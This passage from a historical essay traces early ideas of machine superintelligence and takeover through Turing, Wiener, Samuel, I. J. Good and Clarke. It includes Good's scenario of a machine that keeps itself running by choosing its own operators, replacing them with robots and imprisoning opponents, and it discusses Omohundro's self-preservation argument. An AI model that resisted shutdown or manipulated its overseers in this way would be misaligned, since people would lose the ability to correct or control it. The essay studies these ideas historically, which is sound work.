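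Jones found one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong had trouble following the talk and thought it misused the word "think". He disliked the idea of a thinking machine but said it did not frighten him. The danger passage seems to have made little impression on him, even though he was listening as a professional critic. Copeland dates the first printing of the talk to 1999.

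*A Heretical Theory* was broadcast on *The '51 Society*, which the BBC produced in Manchester for its more popular Home Service. On each programme, a panel discussed a talk by a guest. The regulars included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had both worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. A version of the text seems to have been in print from 1959, in the first edition of his mother's biography of him. Before then, anyone who took the takeover idea from Turing must have heard it on the radio, from Turing himself, or from somebody who knew him. I. J. Good, another wartime colleague, is the obvious candidate for having done so.

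One of Turing's statements did reach a large readership at once. On 11 June 1949 *The Times* quoted him as saying he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field normally covered by the human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He was replying to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had just argued in a public lecture that no machine could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing said the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

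Three days later the paper printed a letter from Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey. He urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. If Turing's views prevailed, he wrote, even materialists would have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". Turing had said nothing about hostility. Trethowan, who had no connection to computing, inferred it from the phrase "compete on equal terms", and he cited the same novel that Turing would name on the radio about two years later. The idea that machines might be hostile was therefore probably obvious enough not to need discovering.

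### Wiener and the literal wish

Wiener's work started from the idea of purpose. During the war he had studied how an anti-aircraft gun could predict the path of an aeroplane, and cybernetics grew partly out of that problem. A machine with feedback has a goal, measures how far it is from reaching it, and corrects itself. An engineer who thinks of machines this way will sooner or later ask what happens if somebody sets the wrong goal.

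In 1949, *The New York Times* invited Wiener to write about "what the ultimate machine age is likely to be", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. The editor rejected two drafts, then asked to see the first again to combine them. Wiener declined. The second draft survives in MIT's archives and contains most of what he would argue for the rest of his life.

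In the draft, Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's 1902 horror story. A father wishes on a magic paw for two hundred pounds. The next day a man from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and gives him two hundred pounds in compensation. Wiener adds the old tales of genies in bottles and concludes that people who can realise their wishes are more likely to do so stupidly than intelligently. He predicts that machines will do what people ask of them "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

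Wiener warned that a factory with almost no employees might follow its orders so literally that it bankrupted its owners. It would also put people out of work on a scale that he called an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He concluded that people could either be humble and live well with the help of the machines or "be arrogant and die".

Wiener published the fables in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), his book on cybernetics for general readers. He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally, while one that can learn resembles the genie, because it is not obliged to decide as people would have, or even in a way they could accept. He therefore told readers to examine the laws governing a machine's actions before letting it decide their conduct. He complained that Americans prided themselves on "know-how" and neglected "know-what",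 by which he meant knowing what their purposes should be.

The same book contains Wiener's answer to Dubarle, who had imagined a machine for governing in a review in *Le Monde*. Wiener took the idea seriously and quoted the review at length. He feared that a group of people would use such machines to increase their power over everyone else. He also feared that politicians, even without a machine, would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He did not fear that the machine would take control of humanity by itself, because he thought it was far too crude and had hardly a trace of a human being's independent purpose.

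In 1950 Wiener considered the possibility that machines would take control and rejected it, at least for any machine then foreseeable. A year later, Turing told a radio audience to expect that outcome.

### Machines too fast to correct

By the end of the 1950s, Wiener thought the danger was closer. He spoke to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959, and *Science* published the lecture in 1960 as "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". As Freethink recounts, he began with Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule people. The prediction had not come true, but Wiener thought the rapid and extensive progress of machines had changed the situation.

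One of Wiener's main pieces of evidence was a program that played draughts, or checkers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written it to improve with practice, and it had learned to play better than he did. Wiener maintained that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He completely rejected the idea, which many people found consoling, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it.

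Wiener argued that a fast machine acts before people understand what it is doing. Even if they are free to criticise its plan, their criticism comes too late, just as a driver may see a wall only when the car is about to hit it. If nobody can step in once the machine has started, it will carry out any mistake in its instructions to the end. People had therefore better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not a colourful imitation of it.

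Wiener applied this to war. Suppose a general staff trains a learning machine on war games and scores each game by some rule for victory. If the rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, even its survival. This requires only that the machine play the game well and quickly, not that it rebel or be more intelligent than the generals overall.

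Another argument in the lecture is closer to Turing's. Wiener said that people want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them and also subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He gave the example of clever Greek slaves in antiquity, philosophers who outwitted their masters. He argued that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more efficient and operate at a higher psychological level.

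Wiener's two arguments do not fit together very well. A machine that obeys to the letter is dangerous because it is too subservient, whereas a philosopher-slave is dangerous because he is not subservient enough. Wiener may have believed that one machine could be both at different stages, but he did not work this out. He developed the argument about literal wishes over fifteen years. He gave much less space to the argument about the slave, which he associated with Butler.

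In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener answered the common claim that people can always turn a machine off. To do so in time, he argued, they must know that the danger point has arrived, and having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know. Samuel had written every line of his draughts program and still could not see how it would beat him. Wiener's treatment is fuller than Turing's, which was a single clause ten years earlier, and it gives a reason the switch might fail even if the machine makes no attempt to resist.

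*God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, was Wiener's final statement on the subject. He took the title from the golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend that a rabbi brings to life as a servant. He discussed machines that learn and machines that can copy themselves, and he returned to his fables. Magic is dangerous, he wrote, because it carries out wishes literally. He added that mechanical slaves would not spare people the trouble of thinking, since deciding what to ask for becomes harder as the machines become more powerful.

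The fables that Wiener treated as variations on one theme describe different accidents. In "The Monkey's Paw" the father's wish leaves out a condition that he would have thought too obvious to mention. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy gives an enchanted broom a reasonable order, to carry water, but has forgotten the word that stops it. In the *Arabian Nights* a fisherman opens a bottle and releases a genie who has already decided to kill whoever frees him. Only the genie has intentions of his own, and the magic in the other two tales need not be intelligent.

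### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote. It does not work by magic, it has no will, and, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in." He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel agreed with much of what Wiener said machines might eventually do, and allowed that one machine might even design and build a second with greater abilities. But it could do so only after somebody had told it how to proceed, and no amount of elaboration would give it a will.

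Samuel's slogan can mean two things. It may mean that, apart from breakdowns, whatever a machine does follows from its program and data, which Turing had granted in his answer to Lovelace. Or it may mean that the programmer has already thought of whatever the machine does. Samuel's own program is a strong counterexample to the second reading, because it could not have learned to beat him if it had contained only the moves he would have thought of.

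Wiener's main argument requires only that the second meaning be false. In the general staff example, the officers put in a rule for victory, and the machine returned a plan that followed from the rule and ruined the country. Samuel could inspect every step and correctly find no magic and no will, but the plan would still ruin the country. If anything, his description makes the danger clearer, because a machine that adds nothing of its own will not supply the common sense that the officers left out.

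Samuel answers the argument from slavery much better. The Greek philosopher had wishes of his own before anybody bought him, so he naturally used his intelligence to pursue them. Intelligence alone does not give a machine such wishes. Later theorists agreed with Samuel on this. Burden describes Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine does not acquire new aims merely by becoming more intelligent.

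But the same theorists found a gap in Samuel's account of the intentions that a machine derives from its orders. Steve Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because it cannot reach the goal otherwise. These would be derived intentions in Samuel's sense, but the programmer would not have wanted them and might not have noticed that they followed from the orders. Neither Samuel nor Wiener saw this in 1960. Wiener could have used the argument to explain how a machine that follows orders literally might come to disobey them.

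Newspapers covered both sides. Some described Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, and in 1960 one ran a headline saying that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over the world. By then a scientifically literate American had almost certainly come across the question. Turing's 1951 remarks never received that kind of publicity.

### What passed between Turing and Wiener

In the introduction to *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener writes that he discussed the fundamental ideas of cybernetics with Turing at Teddington in 1947. He says he spent about three weeks in England that year, on the way to and from a mathematical conference in Nancy, France. He also visited the people building fast computers at Manchester and at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, but he puts most emphasis on the conversation with Turing.

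That sentence establishes that a conversation took place and gives its general subject. Wiener published it within about eighteen months, while Turing was alive and could have corrected it. But Wiener does not mention machines surpassing people or escaping control. The fundamental ideas of cybernetics were feedback and communication, and the two men could easily have discussed those without discussing the fate of humanity.

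In his London lecture of 20 February 1947, before Wiener's trip, Turing said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He also predicted that computers would take over the work of the "masters", the mathematicians who planned the computers' calculations, and that the masters might defend their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and well-chosen gibberish. So Turing did not need Wiener to suggest to him that machines might learn or that clever people would resent being replaced.

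Borrowing by Wiener from Turing is harder to rule out. Wiener could have left Teddington believing more strongly in learning machines, and his warnings of 1949 and 1950 came after the visit. But none of the texts by Turing covered here contains anything like the monkey's paw. Later contact was also easy. *Cybernetics* was famous by 1949, and Jones lists Wiener among those who spoke about computers and related subjects on the BBC in the decade after the war. Under the grades of evidence for independence, the two men's ideas about learning machines in general rate as probable contact. On the danger itself, the texts contain no sign of borrowing in either direction.

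Turing and Wiener do share a source in Samuel Butler, the Victorian satirist who wrote *Erewhon*. Turing's mother said that he was particularly fond of the novel in his late teens, and thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He listed its machine chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper and named the novel on the radio. Wiener opened his 1959 lecture with Butler. Both men cited Butler when they discussed the prospect of machines ruling people, and neither claimed to have discovered anything about it.

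Their arguments otherwise differ more than the usual list suggests. Turing argued from superior intellect, so the danger he described grows as the machine gets cleverer and depends little on its instructions. Wiener was concerned mainly with misdirected purpose, which he saw as a danger in any machine that is fast and hard to interrupt, even one that is stupid in most respects.

Two imaginary machines show how Turing's and Wiener's arguments differ. The first is no more intelligent than a filing clerk, but it controls a country's missiles and launches them within a second whenever an instrument passes a set reading. Wiener's argument gives reason to fear this machine, but Turing's does not. The second is far cleverer than any human being, and its makers have somehow given it exactly the purpose that people really want. Apart from his point about slaves, Wiener's argument gives no reason to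 fear it. Turing would still expect people to feel humbled and to spend their days trying to understand what it was saying.

Turing and Wiener share one premise, that a machine can do what its programmer orders and still do something the programmer did not foresee. Turing used it in 1951 to show that machines could be original, and Wiener used it in 1960 to show that they could be dangerous. Each had sufficient reason to arrive at it without the other, although it might easily have come up in a conversation about learning machines. Turing was answering Lovelace, whose remark his fellow speakers in the BBC series also discussed, and Wiener knew that Samuel had lost to the checkers program he wrote.

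Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* supports the view that these are separate ideas. It lists Turing's 1951 talk for the rapid passage from thinking machines to machine control, but it credits the danger of badly stated goals to Williamson's "With Folded Hands" and leaves Wiener out. The omission is fair on priority, since Williamson was in print first and the tale of the foolish wish is far older than either, but it overlooks what Wiener added. In a fable, the wisher usually has time to regret the wish and often has another one left. Wiener explained why the users of a fast machine might have neither the time nor a second chance, and concluded that they must get the purpose right before they start.

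Neither Turing nor Wiener made the self-improvement claim in full. Turing described machines that become more intelligent through conversation, and Wiener described machines that learn from practice and can copy themselves. Samuel, in his reply, described a machine building a better one, but only to deny that this would matter.

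## I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion, 1951 to 1982

I. J. Good argued in 1958 that machines would surpass people by designing better machines, and he returned to the argument repeatedly until the 1980s. *Humanity’s last invention and our uncertain future*, an article from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes him as a Cambridge-trained mathematician, a Bletchley Park codebreaker and a friend of Turing. His field was Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a degree of belief and revise it as they get evidence, and his papers on machines are full of odds and guesses with dates attached.

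### From a threshold to an explosion

Good's first known remark on the subject is in his review, for the Royal Statistical Society's journal, of *Calculating Instruments and Machines* by Douglas Hartree, an English physicist and computing pioneer (Good, 1951). Hartree had left open the "exciting" question of whether machines would ever "think for themselves", meaning that they would handle symbols in a useful but unpredictable way. Good answered that if future machines could do this, so could machines designed before 1948, given a suitable program and some random numbers in the store. He agreed that the prospect was exciting, since a machine that was nearly human, "or perhaps superhuman", could become "a modern oracle". He wrote that a machine would probably cross the threshold from people's intellectual inferior to their superior if it could do its own programming.

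He then dropped the subject, remarking that such speculations would not suit the matter-of-fact style of Hartree's book. He did not add that a machine that writes its own programs could presumably write itself a better one and then repeat the process. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) cited this page of the review for the idea that intelligent machines would set off explosive progress in science. He had worked the idea out by then, and may have read more into his old sentence than he had originally meant. The review shows that by 1951 he took seriously the idea of machines surpassing humans, but it is weaker evidence that he had thought of self-improvement.

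*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) contains the complete argument. It is the text of a lecture Good gave at an IBM research laboratory on 17 December 1958. Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, hoped it would learn to tell shapes apart without being programmed with descriptions of them. Good was not greatly impressed, and the first contribution he credited to Rosenblatt was the choice of a good name.

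Good's definition of learning already allows for improvement at more than one level. He said that an organisation learns if it has an aim and a procedure for reaching it, and changes that procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making those changes is a "type II" procedure, which the organisation can also learn to improve, and so on at higher levels. He also suggested that an automaton able to recognise a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so improve without outside response.

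On the last page of the text, Good imagines putting a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", to work designing an even better one. He says that an "explosion" will then clearly occur, and that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology and people will no longer need to work. The result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on what the machines do, so Good thinks it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

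That short paragraph contains all four claims about machine superintelligence, which nobody else on the usual list had combined by then. It also connects two of them. People face extermination or Utopia from the machines because the machines have improved one another and now solve the problems. Good asserts this in four sentences and does not defend it.

I. J. Good thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". If so, there would be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the interval and give people a chance to adapt. This is an early argument for choosing a technical route partly because it is slower, whereas Butler had proposed smashing every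 machine and Turing had not proposed any response.

In the 1962 article, published in a collection he edited, Good explained how people might build the first machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but humans existed for only about a million of those years. Good inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would give them a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one. The result would be "explosive" progress, by which he meant far faster than in any earlier science.

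Good's tone was more cheerful than it had been in 1958. He expected the machines to cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation, but also to make useful suggestions about both. He thought people would listen if the machines came in sufficiently impressive boxes. He wanted there eventually to be a single oracle, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. He did not address what the United Nations could do if the merged machine refused its instructions.

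Good did notice that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one, because the better one would replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This removes an obstacle to the explosion, but it gives more power to a machine already known to be selfish. In 1962 Good saw selfishness as a reason the explosion might stall, not yet as a reason to worry about the explosion.

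### The argument of 1965

The best-known version began as talks that Good gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. The published paper, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Much of what follows is a theory of how the brain stores meaning. Good was modifying the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that concepts correspond to groups of neurons that fire together, because he believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". The intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph, which goes roughly as follows:

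1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Some of these would be better than the machine itself, and they could design better ones in turn.
5. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
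6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good did not write out the fourth step. He said only that the machine could design "even better machines", which is not enough to support the argument. Suppose that human engineers, after decades of work, build a machine that is a better engineer than any of them. It would have done their job faster, but it now has to build something better than itself, which is a different and probably harder task that nobody has yet done.

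Even if the machine succeeds, an explosion follows only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design one with twice its ability. If the second machine needs six months for the next doubling, the third needs three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within two years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process. If every doubling takes a year, growth is ordinary exponential growth, and ability after fifteen years is about 33,000 times its starting level. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because the problems get harder more quickly than the designers get better, ability after fifteen years is only sixteen times its starting level.

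The three cases fit one equation, in which the machine's ability, *I*, grows at a rate proportional to *I* raised to the power *k*, with *k* equal to 2, 1 and 0 respectively. On paper, ability becomes infinite in a finite time whenever *k* is above 1. Ability can also level off. If the first new machine is 10 per cent better than its designer, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, no machine is more than about 21 per cent better than the original designer.

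The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine which case applies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast Good's argument in these terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper's central quantity is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky called the matter an open problem.

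Good had considered the possibility of poor returns three years before the 1965 paper. In a note to the 1962 article, he suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might involve "insuperable problems of organisation" and become mentally unbalanced, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He thought this might explain why people are not much more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a bigger head would make people top-heavy, which is not a problem for a machine. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

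Good's remark about the baby Newton is also an assumption about returns. If the step from an ordinary baby to Newton takes only a small percentage more resources, intelligence near the human level is easy to increase. His evidence for this came from evolution and is suggestive at best. Evolution may have been quick over the last million years because intelligence had become easy to add, or because it had only then become worth having. In either case, the evidence covers intelligence only up to Newton's level, and the explosion would begin above that level.

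A better machine must also be built once it has been designed, and the machine in Good's 1958 lecture cost a hundred million dollars. An associate editor of the 1962 collection added a note to the article saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection does not depend on it. A designer who thinks twice as fast will not necessarily finish in half the time, because experiments and manufacturing also take time.

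The danger would remain even if the missing assumption were false. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so it would exceed human ability before it designed anything. People might be unable to control it whether or not it had successors, though an intelligence explosion would make the danger grow faster.

The proviso about docility is also weaker than it looks, because only a machine that is already docile would tell people truthfully how to keep it under control. So people would need some control over the machine before they could safely ask it how to get more. In an extract published by Gizmodo from his book on AI risk, James Barrat points out that people who quote the paragraph usually leave out the proviso and the paper's opening sentence.

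Omitting the proviso removes the paper's warning. Readers who don't see the opening sentence cannot tell that Good was arguing for building the machine, and soon. By Patinkin's test of the central message, the 1965 paper is an argument for ultraintelligence that includes a caution. Good later changed his mind, writing in an autobiographical note of 1998 that he suspected the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction".

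Good's forecasts were too early. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until sometime between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No machine has yet met his definition.

### Why the switch might fail

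Good discusses the danger most fully in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He repeats that an ultraintelligent machine will arrive within a few decades, and emphasises its dangers as well as its promise. The paper also sorts computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and mentions a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries.

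Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power supply. Good answered that "it is not as simple as that", in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggesting good pay and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents, the "neo-Luddites", ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if that was not enough, eventually imprisoned or executed.

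In Good's example, the machine at first only gives advice. Each recommendation looks reasonable to the people who receive it, but by accepting the advice they remove everyone who might have switched the machine off. The machine uses force only at the end, when it hardly needs to. Turing had mentioned switching off in passing, and Wiener had explained that people might not realise in time that they needed to do it. In Good's example, the people best placed to realise this are comfortable and well paid, and are then removed.

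Good assumes that the machine wants to stay on but gives no reason why it would. Samuel, who thought a machine could have only the intentions its programmer gave it, would have asked for one. Omohundro later supplied a reason in his argument about self-preservation. Good's example also assumes that people consult the machine about its own staffing, which they could refuse to do. But refusing would seem fussy if the machine gave good advice about everything else, and the machine might get the same result by advising on budgets or pensions.

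Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, as they should with politicians. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because voters learn about a politician's motives from rivals, journalists and past decisions, and none of these is very reliable even for judging people. A machine that can manage its operators can presumably also manage what they learn about its motives. Good did not explain how to monitor those motives, though "if possible" suggests he saw the difficulty.

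Good did propose an association to study the possibility of an ultraintelligent machine. Even if the chance of one arriving soon was small, he argued, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and said that this was his main reason for raising the matter. By Patinkin's test, he meant this warning more firmly than his earlier ones. He was also the first person on the usual list to ask others to work on the problem together.

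They apparently did not. The paper instead became briefly known because its list of computer generations included the secret codebreaking machine from Good's wartime work. Thirty years passed before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and according to Burden, even the institute first set out to build safe advanced AI and later turned to studying the dangers.

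In the 1970 paper, Good called for safeguards to prevent a machine takeover, but he did not rank human extinction as the worst possible outcome. If people became redundant and died out, he wrote, a society of machines might continue in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to be interested. George Eliot had ended her chapter with much the same picture in 1879. Good assigned such a "zombie" world a utility of zero. He considered it preferable to societies in which most people live in misery while a few live in luxury, which he thought had negative utility.

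In a 1982 paper on ethical machines, Good returned to the question of which aims to give them. In 1958 he had said that the machines' aim should be to serve human beings, as though specifying that aim were simple. Now he observed that after 2,500 years the problems of philosophy were "nowhere near solution", and he asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequately ethical machine. One approach he thought nobody could rule out was to build an ultraintelligent machine first "and then ask it to solve philosophical problems".

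This resembles the proviso of 1965, with ethics in place of control, and it has a similar flaw. If the machine's values are bad, its answers about ethics may serve those values. The idea still has some merit. People can often check an answer they could not have found, as mathematicians do when they follow someone else's proof, and a machine built only to answer questions might be safer than one that runs a country. But nobody has a procedure for checking ethical theories as mathematicians check proofs, and the lack of one has probably slowed progress in ethics over the past 2,500 years.

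### What Good took from other people

Good had more contact with Turing than anyone else on the list. They worked together on German naval codes at Bletchley Park. Donald Michie, a younger codebreaker who later became a leading AI researcher, recalled that the three discussed chess-playing machines and Turing's idea of a "child machine" that could learn. After the war Good taught mathematics at Manchester until 1948, the year Turing arrived there. Both men then belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club that the neurologist John Bates founded in 1949 for people interested in cybernetics. Turing spoke to the club in December 1950 on educating a digital computer.

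Good's writings are consistent with this history. In the 1951 review he says that the question of programs for thinking machines "has received some attention from Turing and others". He opens the 1962 article with Turing's 1950 paper, which he thinks probably helped to provoke the work on learning machines, and his plan to train a machine like a baby closely follows Turing's. Good therefore acknowledges, or very nearly acknowledges, that he took the claim about machines surpassing humans from Turing.

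The takeover claim is harder to grade. Good's review came out in the first part of the journal's volume for 1951, so he had probably written it before Turing's radio talk that May. But Turing brought up the idea so often between 1947 and 1951 that it would be surprising if Good had not heard it from him in person. Good does not say so in any known text, so contact is probable but not confirmed.

None of Turing's known statements describes an intelligence explosion. He came closest in his 1950 paper, where he compared a mind to an atomic pile. Below the "critical size", a stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, and above it the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether something similar might be true of minds and machines, with ideas in place of neutrons. Good's 1958 lecture also refers to a critical size and an explosion, and he had certainly read Turing's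 paper by 1962. He may have taken the image from Turing, but he used it to describe the production of better machines rather than more ideas.

Von Neumann had used both expressions in his 1949 Illinois lectures when discussing automata that build more complex automata, which is closer to what Good meant. The lectures were still unpublished, though Good knew some of von Neumann's work on automata and cited it in 1958. The shared words are poor evidence that he had heard about the lectures, because by 1949 the atomic bomb had made this metaphor for sudden runaway growth familiar to mathematicians.

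Good also knew Wiener. In the 1958 lecture, he mentions Wiener telling him that a famous paper on networks of idealised neurons, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, was based on Wiener's earlier unpublished work. Good's advice to give machines the aim of serving human beings has something in common with the advice about purposes that Wiener had been publishing since 1950. However, Good gave his advice a year before Wiener's lecture on automation, and it includes none of Wiener's fables about literal wishes. The grade is again probable contact, and the resemblance is slight enough to need no special explanation.

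Before Samuel conceded in 1960 that one machine might build a better one, Good had already said so in a lecture to Samuel's employer, IBM, which printed it. Nothing shows that Samuel had read the lecture, but the idea appeared twice within one company in under two years, which is poor evidence of independent discovery.

Good himself pointed to science fiction as another possible source. After describing the intelligence explosion in his 1965 paper, he added that it was "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He did not name any stories. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) would fit, though Good may or may not have read it. The remark shows at least that he knew of fictional versions and did not regard the basic idea as his own. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as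 CSER notes.

Good's word "seldom" is a different kind of evidence. He had worked with Turing, talked to Wiener, lectured at IBM and dined with the British cyberneticists, so he was as likely as anyone to hear of the intelligence explosion if scientists were discussing it widely in the early 1960s. He found it curious that so few were. This counts against the theory that the self-improvement claim was circulating among scientists, although the vaguer idea that machines might take over plainly was.

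### Von Neumann's "singularity"

Accounts of Good's intelligence explosion often include a remark by the Polish-American mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 memoir of his friend von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero.

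Burden describes this as a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid, and that is all Ulam reported. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines, or machines of any kind. Von Neumann had worked on nuclear weapons and weather forecasting as well as computers, and the remark would make sense even if computers did not exist. It shares with Good's argument the idea of acceleration and a suspicion that people cannot see past a certain point. It does not include the surpassing claim or the self-improvement claim, and it gives no mechanism for the acceleration.

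Neither the remark nor the Illinois lectures show that von Neumann had the whole idea. He drew no conclusion about human life in the lectures, and as far as Ulam recorded the conversation, he said nothing about automata in it. Ulam's memoir appeared some months before Good spoke at IBM, so Good could have read it, but he did not need it for his own argument. Vernor Vinge later combined von Neumann's word, "singularity," with Good's mechanism.

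## Other statements from the 1960s to the 1980s

Turing, Wiener and Good all knew one another, so their agreement is poor evidence that the danger was so widely discussed that anyone might have picked up the idea. People outside their circle would provide better evidence. Between 1961 and 1987, a science-fiction writer, a Polish novelist, several engineers and some well-known computer scientists all wrote about machines surpassing people, but several of them had links to Good or Wiener.

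### A tired old cliché

The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote a series of essays about the future for *Playboy* in 1961 and collected them the next year as *Profiles of the Future*. One chapter, "The Obsolescence of Man", is about thinking machines. The blogger Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces much of the chapter from the 1999 edition. Clarke had updated the book by then, but the changes Arsov notes in this chapter mostly concern scale, such as how small a computer as complex as the brain could be.

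Clarke begins with the ape-like creatures that first used sticks and stones. Tool use favored an upright posture and skilled hands, and made large teeth unnecessary. The tool users therefore evolved into human beings, and the ape-men died out. Clarke expects humans to be succeeded in a similar way, but by the tool itself, writing that "the machine is going to take over."

He immediately adds that this is "hardly an original idea" and calls it a "tired old cliché", too worn out for any self-respecting science-fiction writer. He openly borrows the idea and gives an unusually thorough account of its sources, tracing it back through Čapek's *R.U.R.*, Butler's *Erewhon*, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the Faust legend to Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth.

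Clarke's own argument is about materials. Evolution had to build the eye out of water and jelly, and he considers the result a marvel but a poor camera. The brain has similar handicaps, because its cells are slow and bulky and the body must keep rebuilding them. He cites a calculation by von Neumann that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones. Machines can also withstand the cold of space and journeys lasting centuries, so Clarke expects intelligence to develop furthest in space, without people.

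Clarke supports the control claim by quoting Wiener, in nearly the same words as Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture *Science* printed in 1960. Clarke concludes that even machines less intelligent than people might escape control through sheer speed. He then says there is nothing to fear, and writes that "the higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." He thinks the hostile machine is a comic-strip absurdity and that people who believe in it are projecting their own aggression.

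He gives no argument for that sentence. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever slaves and expected greater intelligence to make them less obedient, whereas Clarke expected it to make them friendlier. Both assumed that a machine's aims change in a predictable direction as it becomes more intelligent. Neither conclusion follows if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

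Clarke accepts displacement calmly, asking why people should expect their species to be immortal when no individual is. The chapter therefore contains the surpassing, control and displacement claims but no warning. It mentions machines that repair and reproduce themselves, but in the passages Arsov quotes, these machines do not design better ones.

Other publications show that the theme was familiar in this period. According to promotional copy for Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, machines would be more intelligent than the most intelligent humans by 2100. TechRadar's *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* recounts that Clarke told the BBC at the 1964 World's Fair in New York that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines. In his 1964 *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Gilbert Burck gave a reassuring answer much like Samuel's, writing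 that a computer's performance depends "at bottom" on the intelligence of the person who instructs it.

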